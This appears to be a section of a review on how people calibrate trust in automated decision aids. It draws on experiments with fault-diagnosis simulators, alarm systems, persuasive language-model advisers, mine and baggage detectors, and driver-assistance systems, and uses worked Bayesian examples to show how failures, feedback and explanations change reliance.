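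### How the same failure can teach too little or too much

The averages in these experiments may hide large differences between users. A simple model with invented numbers shows how two people who both begin with a high opinion of an aid can draw very different conclusions from the same failure.

The first user expects the aid to be right 99 percent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen 99 successes and one failure. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(99, 1). Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second. If the aid then gives ten diagnoses and two are false, the belief becomes Beta(107, 3), and expected reliability falls to 107 ÷ 110, or about 97.3 percent.

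The second user has an all-or-none belief, which the questionnaire on the perfect automation schema measures. This user thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the aid is perfect and a 5 percent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. Expected reliability is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5 percent. Since a perfect aid cannot fail, one failure rules out the first possibility, and expected reliability drops to 50 percent. Later successes cannot raise it again, because this user does not consider the possibility that an aid is good but imperfect.

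The table adds a third user, who also expects 99 percent but holds the belief only as firmly as if it came from ten cases.

| User | At the start | After one failure | After ten cases, two of them failures | After 20 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief, Beta(99, 1) | 99% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Loose belief, Beta(9.9, 0.1) | 99% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 94.8% |
| All-or-none belief | 97.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

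If the aid is right 80 percent of the time, as two failures in ten would suggest, the firm believer still overrates it by 17 points, while the all-or-none believer now underrates it by 30. But if the aid is right 99 percent of the time and a trainer staged both failures, the firm believer's reluctance to change is an advantage.

The first and third users would rate the aid as equally reliable, so a trainer could not tell from their ratings how they would react to a failure. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how firmly people held their beliefs by also asking how accurate they would think an AI was if its next answer were right, and how accurate if it were wrong. A larger gap between the two answers indicated a less firmly held belief.

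A small change in expected reliability can also change behaviour a lot. When the firm believer's estimate falls from 99 to 97.3 percent, the expected chance of an error nearly triples, from 1 to 2.7 percent. Suppose that a check takes one unit of effort and always reveals an error, and that following a false diagnosis wastes 50 units. Before the failures, the expected waste from skipping a check is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 units, which is less than the effort of checking. Afterwards it is about 1.4 units, so checking is worth the effort.

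After 20 more correct diagnoses, the expected loss from skipping a check is still about 1.15 units. It would take 40 in a row to make skipping no worse than checking. A user can therefore regain some trust and still have good reason to keep checking. This could explain why the AutoCAMS students kept checking while their trust recovered, although the experiment did not test this.

People follow such calculations only roughly. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as the Beta calculation prescribes.

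That average combines two very different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 percent of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The rest moved nearly as far as the calculation prescribes. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and slightly more likely to do so after an error than after an equally surprising success.

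Someone may learn from a failure without changing their estimate. For the firm believer, a first failure lowers expected reliability by only one point, and a person who thinks in round numbers might not bother to move a slider that far. But some participants never changed their estimate in 30 trials, even though their estimates were off by an average of about 30 points by the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else. They had seen about as many surprises as the others, so showing them more failures might not have helped.

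Strict all-or-none believers were probably uncommon among the AutoCAMS students, since average trust recovered after the early failure. But with 22 students, the average could easily have recovered even if a few of them lost trust permanently.

### Looking without seeing

In the AutoCAMS experiment, checking often failed to reveal an error, although the calculation of when checking is worthwhile assumed that it always would. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

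Of the eleven students who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right, but it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that student could not clearly explain the decision to follow it. Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

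Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They first suspected it in the other experiment in their 2012 article, in which 42 students received 18 correct diagnoses from an aid and then a false one. Eighteen students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Of 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

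The timing of the clicks suggests why some students followed the aid's false diagnosis. While the aid was right, they spent as long on each reading as the students who would later catch the error. When the false diagnosis came, the students who caught it slowed down, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The students answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have filled a gap in their memory with the value that the aid's diagnosis implied. The timing does not depend on memory, but a student who noticed a contradictory reading and quickly dismissed it would also have kept to the usual pace. Together, they still make it likely that many of these students checked the readings out of habit, without taking in what they saw.

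How often students err despite opening all the necessary readings seems to vary. In these two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a false diagnosis had opened them all. In the earlier experiment with missed faults, only three or four out of about 17 had done so. The students in that experiment checked much less, so more of them could err by not looking.

Prompting people to open more readings cannot help those who already open them all. A failure might also make them concentrate harder, but Manzey and colleagues did not report whether the early failure reduced one kind of error more than the other. So correcting the belief that an aid does not err does not necessarily restore attention. Putting the information in plain view may not restore it either. Merritt and colleagues cite two studies in which moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency.

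People can also become more careful without learning anything new about the aid. In another AutoCAMS experiment, 32 students worked one session during the day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings at night and 92 percent during the day, almost the same difference as the early failure had made. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, one of the 16 students who received it at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who received it during the day. At night, the students reported making more effort and responded more slowly to a secondary task. The aid had given them no new reason to doubt it, so they seem to have checked more carefully because they doubted their own alertness.

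## Which failures teach: feedback, type, difficulty and timing

Operators in AutoCAMS soon found out when they had accepted a false diagnosis, but the errors of many other aids are harder to discover. Someone who asks a language model for dietary or career advice may not learn for years, if ever, that the advice was wrong, and an undiscovered error cannot change anyone's beliefs about the aid.

### Finding out that the aid was wrong

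Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on how much depends on this discovery (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

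In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. During the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer.

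The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never did. In both, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer and every switch was overreliance. The table shows how many students switched in the fifth conversation.

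| Model's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to follow a model that had always been wrong than one that had always been right. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48 and 38 percent in the last column could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse model. All participants in the first two experiments had read that the model might not always be correct and that they should think critically, so this warning did not make up for the missing feedback.

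The third experiment also shows a drawback of feedback. Students who learned that the model had been right four times followed its wrong advice 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent of those who had the same conversations without feedback. Jones and colleagues did not test this difference separately, but with roughly 40 to 60 students in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing the model's record did not help students recognise that its fifth piece of advice was wrong.

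Feedback mattered even without a persuasive conversation. Other students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint that named an answer. They followed these hints much less often than students in the conversations followed arguments, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25 percent switched if the earlier hints had been right and 6 percent if the hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

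### Noticing an error without learning from it

Students learned so little without feedback partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Each student had been confidently right about two of the first four and confidently wrong about the other two. A model that was always right and a model that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not tell the models apart by counting agreements.

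People often have better clues than these participants did. The researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong, and 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were incorrect. An accountant who asks a model about bookkeeping is right far more often than that and can use what she knows to test the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people did learn, without feedback, how good an adviser was.

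But the students without feedback did partly notice the model's errors. In the second experiment, when the model disputed one of their first four answers, they switched 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. Afterwards they rated the model that was always wrong as more often mistaken. Yet in the fifth conversation it persuaded them as often as the model that was always right. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, users need someone or something to confirm the errors they suspect before they learn that a model is unreliable.

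Even confirmed errors had a limited effect on behaviour. In the first experiment, students who had seen the model fail all four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61 percent still took its advice on a question they were unsure about.

In the fourth experiment, everyone received feedback, and online participants talked either to another participant or to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Most participants trusted GPT-5 before it had any record. In the group where it would be right half the time, 74 percent switched to its answer when it first disagreed with them. In the fifth conversation, after it had been right twice and wrong twice, 55 percent of this group switched, compared with 90 percent of those for whom it had been right four times. The two errors lowered trust more than the two successes raised it.

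These were five short conversations in one session, with no reward for accuracy, and the researchers had told the models to argue for false answers. A commercial assistant makes mistakes less often and not on purpose. Feedback was either immediate and indisputable or absent, whereas a real user might hear about a mistake weeks later from a colleague who could also be wrong.

### Feedback that did not change trust

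In a very different task, people received feedback hundreds of times without adjusting their trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, split 51 to 49. Participants saw an automated assistant's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

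Trust did not follow these changes in either group. People who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and the analysis found no sign that the gap narrowed, even though their assistant ended up guessing while the other group's became perfect.

However, participants' own accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, most of all in the group that began with the perfect assistant. Holland and Neyedli see this as a sign of complacency, since people apparently kept following the assistant as it got worse. That may be too harsh, because when an image is almost evenly split, participants may have little to go on except the advice, and following a poor assistant doesn't lower their accuracy if their own guesses are no better.

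It is harder to explain why trust barely moved, since it fell after errors and rose after successes in the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues. Those participants rated their trust after every answer, which may have made them react to the latest outcome. A gradual decline may also be harder to notice than a single failure. A trainer cannot assume that people who see the correct answers will keep an accurate count of how often the machine is right.

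### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways an aid can first fail. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control task. After several trials with perfect advice, one group received wrong advice and another received none. A control group worked without an aid from the start.

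While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less demanding. When its advice was then missing, people were slower and modestly less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier comparisons had mixed up the kind of error with how far people expected it, whereas here both failures were unexpected. The result agrees with the 2016 comparison of training methods, in which a false diagnosis also caused more errors than a missed fault.

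This evidence compares how much harm the failures do, not how much users learn from them. But wrong advice may also be harder to learn from. A user who expects a recommendation and gets none can see that something is wrong, whereas a wrong recommendation looks like a right one until its consequences appear or someone corrects it. Feedback should therefore matter most for wrong advice. The same reasoning applies to an alarm that fails to sound, since silence usually means that all is well.

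### What people learn from false alarms and misses

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, studied how people respond to an alarm that keeps failing in the same way. For an hour, 120 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, operated a simulated farm vehicle. They used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square in place while avoiding deer. They could see outside only while holding down the space bar, and they could not control the square while they looked. An automatic warning system was supposed to turn red whenever a deer appeared.

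The system was right in 229 of 240 fifteen-second periods, or about 95 percent. Half the participants saw ten false alarms and one miss, and the other half saw the reverse. Both kinds of error had the same consequences if participants failed to catch them, and participants immediately saw an on-screen message about any collision.

People who experienced mostly false alarms looked outside more often when the warning was red and less often when it was off. Those who experienced mostly misses did the opposite. Both groups sensibly focused their checking where the system had been wrong. This adjustment took time. When the errors were spread over the hour, younger participants who had experienced only misses took about 30 minutes to begin accepting red warnings without looking.

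Their adjustment did not protect them from the other kind of error. Of 140 people, including 20 young farmers who did the same task in a separate experiment, only 17 (12 percent) caught the final, unfamiliar error, compared with 54 percent for the rest. Bahner and colleagues had similarly found that trainees who experienced missed faults did not become more careful about diagnoses.

The obvious remedy is to let trainees experience both kinds of failure, and Sanchez had already tried this on a small scale. In a practice session, every participant encountered eight correct warnings, one miss and one false alarm. After ten errors of one kind in the main session, that single example of the other kind protected few of them. No group practised without it, so it may still have helped a little.

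The farmers generalized more broadly from the same errors. Among those who experienced mostly misses, at least 70 percent kept checking red warnings throughout the hour, although none of those warnings had yet been false. Sanchez suggests that they were used to farm machinery that rarely errs unless it is broken, so they may have taken any error as a sign of a permanent fault. This resembles all-or-none belief, though nobody measured the farmers' beliefs. Or they may have understood better than the students how serious it can be to hit something with a combine harvester. With ten farmers in each group, the difference is only suggestive.

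### Errors on easy and difficult tasks

Two experiments published in 2006 tested whether the effect of seeing an aid fail depends on how hard the task is for the person. People searched for targets with an imperfect aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones.

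Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less than those whose aid failed only on difficult trials. They also performed worse overall and disagreed with the aid more on difficult trials, where they needed help most. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

One likely reason is that people can recognise an easy error themselves. If a target is in plain view and the aid reports nothing, the user can see the mistake without an experimenter pointing it out. Jones and colleagues found a similar effect of confidence when they combined their experiments. They estimated that a language model talked people out of a correct answer about 82 percent of the time if they had been 50 percent confident, but 60 percent if they had been 90 percent confident.

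An easy error also seems to reveal more about the aid's ability. Suppose that a user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the aid is good and a 10 percent chance that it is poor, with these invented error rates:

| Aid | Errors on easy cases | Errors on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 20% |
| Poor | 20% | 40% |

The odds that the aid is good start at 9 to 1. An error on a difficult case is twice as likely from a poor aid, so it halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82 percent chance that the aid is good. An error on an easy case is 20 times as likely from a poor aid, so it reduces the odds to 0.45 to 1, or a 31 percent chance. The accuracy the user expects from the aid on difficult cases starts at 78 percent. It falls to about 76 percent after an error on a difficult case, but to 66 percent after an error on an easy one.

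The calculation is sound if the same cases are easy for both the user and the aid. This is a fair assumption about another person, since someone who gets simple sums wrong will probably struggle with algebra, but it often fails for machines. The contrast detector might mistake an obvious shadow for a soldier and still find a camouflaged soldier that no human would notice. A user who dismissed the detector because of the shadow would lose its help in finding camouflaged soldiers.

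Trainees will see an error on an easy case at once and remember it, so a trainer may choose one to make an impression. The experiments from 2006 suggest that such an error could also make trainees reject good advice on difficult cases. An error on a difficult case should do less damage to general trust in the aid, but trainees may not recognise it without feedback. As a remedy, the experimenters suggested giving operators specific information about what the aid cannot do.

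### When the failures happen

Sanchez also varied the timing of the errors. A third of the 120 participants encountered the eleven errors spread over the whole hour. Another third encountered them all in the first half, and the rest in the second half, after 30 minutes without an error.

At the end of the hour, the group with errors in the second half trusted the system least. Sanchez attributes this mainly to how recent the errors were. But the spread-out group's last error also came in the 58th minute, so the time since the last failure cannot be the whole explanation. More of the second-half group's errors were recent, and they had first used the system for half an hour without errors, which may have raised their expectations.

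Holland and Neyedli's results suggest the opposite, since their participants' trust seemed to depend on how the assistant performed at first. The tasks differ too much to tell which pattern is more typical. An abrupt series of errors after a perfect half hour may be harder to overlook than a gradual decline.

The conditions ranked differently on checking than on trust. Over the hour, participants looked outside more when errors were spread out than when they all came in the first half, although the effect of timing depended on the kind of error. The group with early errors most resembles trainees who encounter failures in a course and then work with an aid that rarely fails. This group's habits persisted after the errors stopped. In the error-free half hour that followed, younger participants who had met false alarms still checked red warnings more than those who had met misses.

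A failure may also need to come after people have begun to rely on the aid. When the first error came after 30 minutes without one, noticeably more people looked outside in the next period than in the one before. The other two groups showed no clear increase. Sanchez points out that most people were already looking outside in the first minute, so an error at that stage could hardly raise the number.

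This fits the AutoCAMS experiment with an early failure, because those students had already practised with an aid that made no errors. A course could reasonably start with correct advice, introduce failures once trainees are used to it, and spread them over the remaining time. Neither experiment compared training courses arranged in these ways, so this suggestion is an inference from what people did while using the aid.

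### Planning the failures in a course

Feedback has the best support of anything a trainer might add, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to get feedback or none. But showing trainees the correct answers may not be enough, since those who practise with a good aid may never see it fail. They would then be like the students who learned that the model had been right four times and then followed it when it was wrong.

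Bahner and colleagues advise including failures of every function, but this advice is still an inference. Sanchez's practice session suggests that one example of each kind may be too few, at least if people later encounter many errors of a single kind. Cautious training would repeat the rarer kinds from time to time.

The extra checking that staged failures encourage can interfere with other work. In Sanchez's simulator, older participants who had experienced mostly misses let the square drift to the edge more often than those who had experienced mostly false alarms, because they kept leaving it to look outside. Showing failures at their true rate would avoid exaggerating them but might still leave people with an inaccurate impression. Most of Sanchez's participants underestimated the system's reliability after using it for an hour.

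A trainer could instead state the program's real error rate separately from the examples. An instructor who includes three wrong readings among 20 X-rays could say that she added them on purpose and that the program misreads about one X-ray in 100. Trainees would then practice catching errors without having to guess the rate from the exercise. None of these experiments compared people who did and did not receive such an explanation.

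## Explaining why an aid errs

Staged failures show trainees that an aid can be wrong, but trainees must still work out how often and when it errs. An instructor could tell them, which takes less time and can cover failures too rare or dangerous to stage. However, an influential set of studies on such explanations began with the problem of people losing trust in good aids after seeing them make mistakes, rather than with complacency.

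### Trust after an explanation

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. As in the group's 2001 experiment, the students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Knowing why increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

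Restoring trust in this way could have helped most students in the group's earlier experiments, who had stuck with their own answers even when they knew that the detector was far more accurate. But the explanation also increased trust in aids that did not warrant it. It made students more willing to follow the aid without making them more careful about when to do so.

Whether extra reliance helps depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone would judge 80 pictures in 100 correctly. If an explanation persuades the student always to follow an aid that is right 95 times, the score rises by 15. If the aid is right only 60 times, the same explanation lowers the score by 20. A trainer who explains an aid's errors to get people to check it more could therefore lead them to check it less.

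### How a known cause limits the damage

An error with no known cause could mean the aid is bad at its job. If the user knows the aid has trouble with shadows, an error on a shadowed picture reveals much less about how it will do on other pictures. The user can treat the error as bounded, or limited to a certain set of cases.

Explaining why an aid errs should matter most to people with an all-or-none belief, because it can introduce them to the idea that an aid can be good but imperfect.

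The all-or-none user in the earlier invented example thought there was a 5 percent chance that the aid was broken and right only half the time. After a single error, that user was certain that the aid was broken.

Now suppose the aid is a soldier detector, and an instructor explains beforehand that even a sound one errs on 40 percent of pictures with heavy shadows and 2.5 percent of clear ones. A fifth of the pictures have heavy shadows, so a sound detector is right 90 percent of the time. The user initially expects the detector to be right 88 percent of the time. An error on a shadowed picture lowers this expectation only to 87.5 percent, because a sound detector is nearly as likely to make that error (40 percent) as a broken one (50 percent). An error on a clear picture lowers it to 69.5 percent, because a broken detector is 20 times as likely to make that error.

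So the explanation should preserve trust only after errors that fit it. To benefit, the user has to check whether each error really involved a heavy shadow. Someone who blames shadows for every mistake could go on trusting a broken detector for a long time, which is one way an explanation could produce the unwarranted trust that Dzindolet and colleagues found.

### Causes that guide checking and causes that excuse

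An explanation of why an aid errs could preserve people's trust in it. It could also help them find its errors, but only if they recognise risky cases before they decide whether to follow the aid.

The same invented detector shows how much this matters. Of 100 pictures, 20 have heavy shadows, and these contain eight of the detector's ten errors. The example assumes that the user has time to check 20 pictures and that a check always reveals any error present.

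| What the user does | Pictures checked | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Feels reassured by the explanation and checks nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the explanation and checks 20 pictures at random | 20 | 2 on average |
| Recognises and checks every shadowed picture | 20 | 8 |
| Recognises 15 shadowed pictures and mistakes five clear ones for shadowed | 20 | About 6 on average |
| Checks every shadowed picture, but the explanation is wrong and errors are equally common everywhere | 20 | 2 on average |

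A true and usable explanation helps the user catch four times as many errors for the same effort. If the explanation is false, checking is no better than picking pictures at random, and the user may be less suspicious of the clear pictures than before.

Some explanations give a cause but no condition that anyone could check. "The detector sometimes fails because recognising people is a hard problem for computers" may be true, but it applies equally to every picture. It makes errors easier to forgive but doesn't help the user find them. "The detector often marks the shadows under bushes" shows the user where to check for errors. Both explanations might restore trust, so a trust questionnaire could not show which was more useful.

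### Giving an error rate

A trainer may know how often an aid errs without knowing why. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias...*, tested how useful this information is with programs that look for naval mines in sonar images. Missing a mine is so dangerous that designers usually set such programs to mark anything suspicious, which causes many false alarms.

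Seventy young adults searched images for mines, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. They used the aid for two blocks of 100 images, half of which contained a mine. The aid was right on 83 images in each block, but the experimenters changed the mix of errors.

| Aid's setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine | Rectangles that marked a real mine |
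|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 6 | 11 | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Many false alarms | 12 | 5 | 45 of 57 (79%) |

All participants heard that the aid was imperfect and that its number of false alarms could change, and they saw an example of each kind of error. Before each block, the experimenters told only one of the two groups which setting was in use and what rate of false alarms to expect, 12 or 24 percent.

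The informed group trusted the aid more, though the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. When the aid gave more false alarms, uninformed participants reported mines more readily, although mines were no more common, while informed participants hardly changed how readily they reported them. Knocton and colleagues suggest that informed participants paid closer attention to the rectangles and were more willing to overrule them.

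If so, it did not help them find mines, since the two groups did not differ detectably in how well they told mines from other objects. The aid itself did not help much either. After some practice, participants were right about 84 percent of the time without it and 81 or 82 percent with it.

Surprisingly, people trusted the aid more after hearing how often it raised false alarms, even though the script overstated the rate. It gave 12 and 24 percent as shares of all trials, but these were shares of the images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 6 and 12 percent. Trust may have risen because the script also justified the false alarms. It said that the commander had chosen the setting and that more false alarms might mean more mines found. Participants may therefore have accepted false alarms as necessary for safety, in which case the information worked partly as an excuse. The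 experiment cannot separate the effect of the stated rate from that of the justification.

Knocton and colleagues recommend that future research look at the share of alarms that are correct. A user who sees a rectangle does not know whether the image contains a mine, so a rate for images without mines is harder to apply than the fact that 79 percent of rectangles mark real mines. Because this figure is the same for every rectangle, it can help users decide how much checking is worthwhile but not which rectangles to check.

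The wording of an aid's reliability rate can also matter. *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment in which some people read that an aid was right about 80 percent of the time and others read that it failed 20 percent of the time. Those who read the positive version were less inclined to accept the aid's judgement that no target was present. The wording did not affect how people responded when the aid reported a target, or how well they performed.

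### Conditions that users cannot recognise

Chavaillaz and colleagues also tested a causal explanation, citing the 2003 soldier studies as their model. They asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin baggage. An aid put a red frame around any object it classed as a weapon. It was right on 91 percent of images for half the students and 72 percent for the other half. All the students read that the aid might sometimes be wrong. Half also read that it could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked similar.

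The explanation had no detectable effect on students' trust, how often they followed the aid or how well they found weapons. But it slowed their responses to bags that contained a weapon, which took 1.59 seconds with the explanation and 1.37 without it. Its one apparent benefit was that students found the task less demanding when the aid was unreliable and its false alarms were obvious.

Chavaillaz and colleagues offer some reasons why their results differ from those of the soldier studies. The explanation they gave students was short, and students had no chance to practise applying it. Participants in the soldier studies also received feedback on their performance, which may have made the explanation more convincing. Students in the baggage study received feedback on 32 practice images but none during the 256 images of the main test. The trust questionnaire may also not have been sensitive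 enough to detect a change, since students rated the two versions of the aid similarly even though one made three times as many errors.

Another possible reason is that the students could not use the explanation. To see that a framed object only resembles a knife, students must already know that it is not a knife, which is what they were trying to work out. In contrast, someone can notice a shadow without knowing whether a soldier is there.

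For half the students, the explanation also described the aid's behavior poorly. To study the effect of obvious errors, the experimenters had made the aid's false alarms for these students mark objects that did not look like weapons, such as a plastic box. But the explanation was no more effective when the false alarms marked objects that resembled weapons. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest showing trainees examples of harmless objects that the aid marks, which would at least give them particular shapes to watch for instead of a general statement about similarity.

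*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger group and a weakness that is even harder to spot in a given case. In October 2025, 418 adults in the UK judged how well an AI system had assessed 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a photograph, a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, a map of the areas that most influenced that score, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the system had learned from.

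Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. The first contained no examples, the second gave examples of confident predictions, the third gave examples of unconfident ones, and the fourth gave one of each. The fifth included this pair of examples and described a limitation of the system, that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change its output even though the lesion is the same.

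Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance, such as the share of a participant's 15 cases that the system got right. A closer match meant that the participant was better calibrated.

Examples alone made little difference, whether they showed the system at its best or its worst. The introduction that disclosed the limitation differed in its effects from the one without examples only on the case-by-case ratings, where calibration differed significantly on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The introductions had no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. Ventura and colleagues call the effects on the case-by-case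 ratings inconsistent, so the experiment does not show that disclosing limitations reliably improves calibration.

Participants could not have used the disclosure to pick out bad predictions, because they saw one fixed photograph of each lesion and could not rotate it to see whether the score changed. The limitation was a reason to doubt every prediction a little. If people could upload several photographs of the same lesion and compare the scores, they could use the disclosure to test a prediction.

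Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved with experience over the 15 cases. But participants, like the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, could not tell when the system had been wrong, because they never learned which lesions were melanomas.

Ventura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases accounted for about 31 to 33 percent of the variation in how well the case-by-case ratings were calibrated, and the introductions for about 3 percent. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured calibration. The system's accuracy differed from one set of 15 cases to another, so people with different sets would have appeared to differ in calibration even if everyone had rated every prediction 70. The gap was much smaller in the ratings themselves, where the cases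 accounted for 6 or 7 percent of the variation and the introductions for about 5.

The experiment also measured only judgements. Participants did not have to decide whether a lesion needed a doctor's attention, so nobody could follow bad advice or reject good advice. Their ratings of trust and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87), which suggests that many people treated the two as much the same question. How a disclosure like this would affect reliance remains unknown.

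### Telling drivers about a car's limits

Drivers can make better use of an explanation because they can often see a difficult situation coming. Researchers have used driving simulators to test whether people who know a car's limits beforehand lose less trust in it when it reaches those limits.

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, put 47 people in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. The researchers told about half the drivers that large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could cause reflections and glare that interfered with the sensors. They also described in detail what the car would then do, and let these drivers experience a malfunction during practice. The other drivers heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

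Halfway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned for some people in each group, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale at intervals throughout. A useful comparison is an earlier experiment by the same team, in which drivers practised a malfunction but received no reason for it.

| Preparation | Drivers who had the malfunction | Trust before it | Trust just after it | Trust at the next rating |
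|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and practice | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Neither | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice without a reason (earlier experiment) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |

Trust dipped among the unprepared drivers and barely moved among those who had both the explanation and the practice. The second experiment cannot show which of the two kept trust steady. The earlier one suggests it was the explanation, since trust dropped by more than half a point among drivers who had already met a malfunction during practice. However, the two experiments used different games, and drivers in the earlier one also had to take over the steering at times.

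Even the main result is tentative. Kraus and colleagues tested the groups separately and found a significant dip in trust only among the unprepared drivers, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups' dips. With about a dozen people in each group, the difference could be chance. The explanation also prevented only a brief loss of trust, since the unprepared drivers' trust had almost recovered by the next rating. However, describing the car's weakness did not noticeably reduce trust beforehand.

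Kraus and colleagues cite the 2003 soldier studies as evidence that information about an aid helps people reach appropriate levels of trust, though in those studies it also increased unwarranted trust. Their own experiment doesn't settle whether information makes trust more appropriate, because they measured only what drivers said about their trust and did not record whether the informed drivers looked up from the game when they approached a white truck.

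An experiment in Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, did measure something like this. It concerned adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Three groups of 17 people drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, each group with a different description of the system:

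| Description | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Correct, including the problems that would occur | Rose steadily |
| Idealised, leaving out the problems | Fell steadily without recovering |
| Overcritical, adding problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Every group used the same system and met the same problems, so these differences came from what people had read. Accurate forewarning prevented the loss of trust here, rather than only reducing it. Even exaggerated warnings lowered trust only at the start, although drivers tended to forget the problems that never occurred.

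The uninformed drivers' trust in the cruise control did not recover the way trust in the self-driving car had. That car malfunctioned once and brought itself safely to a stop, whereas the cruise control had the same weaknesses on every drive, and drivers had to compensate for them. Repeated problems may do more lasting damage to trust than a single incident that the machine resolves by itself.

Beggiato gave all the drivers a visual task to work on while driving, to check whether the informed drivers had stopped paying attention as their trust rose. Drivers who expect trouble should put the task aside and watch the road, and the correctly informed drivers did so when the situations they had read about arose. They trusted the system more with each drive but still became more careful where it was likely to fail. The soldier studies had not found this combination.

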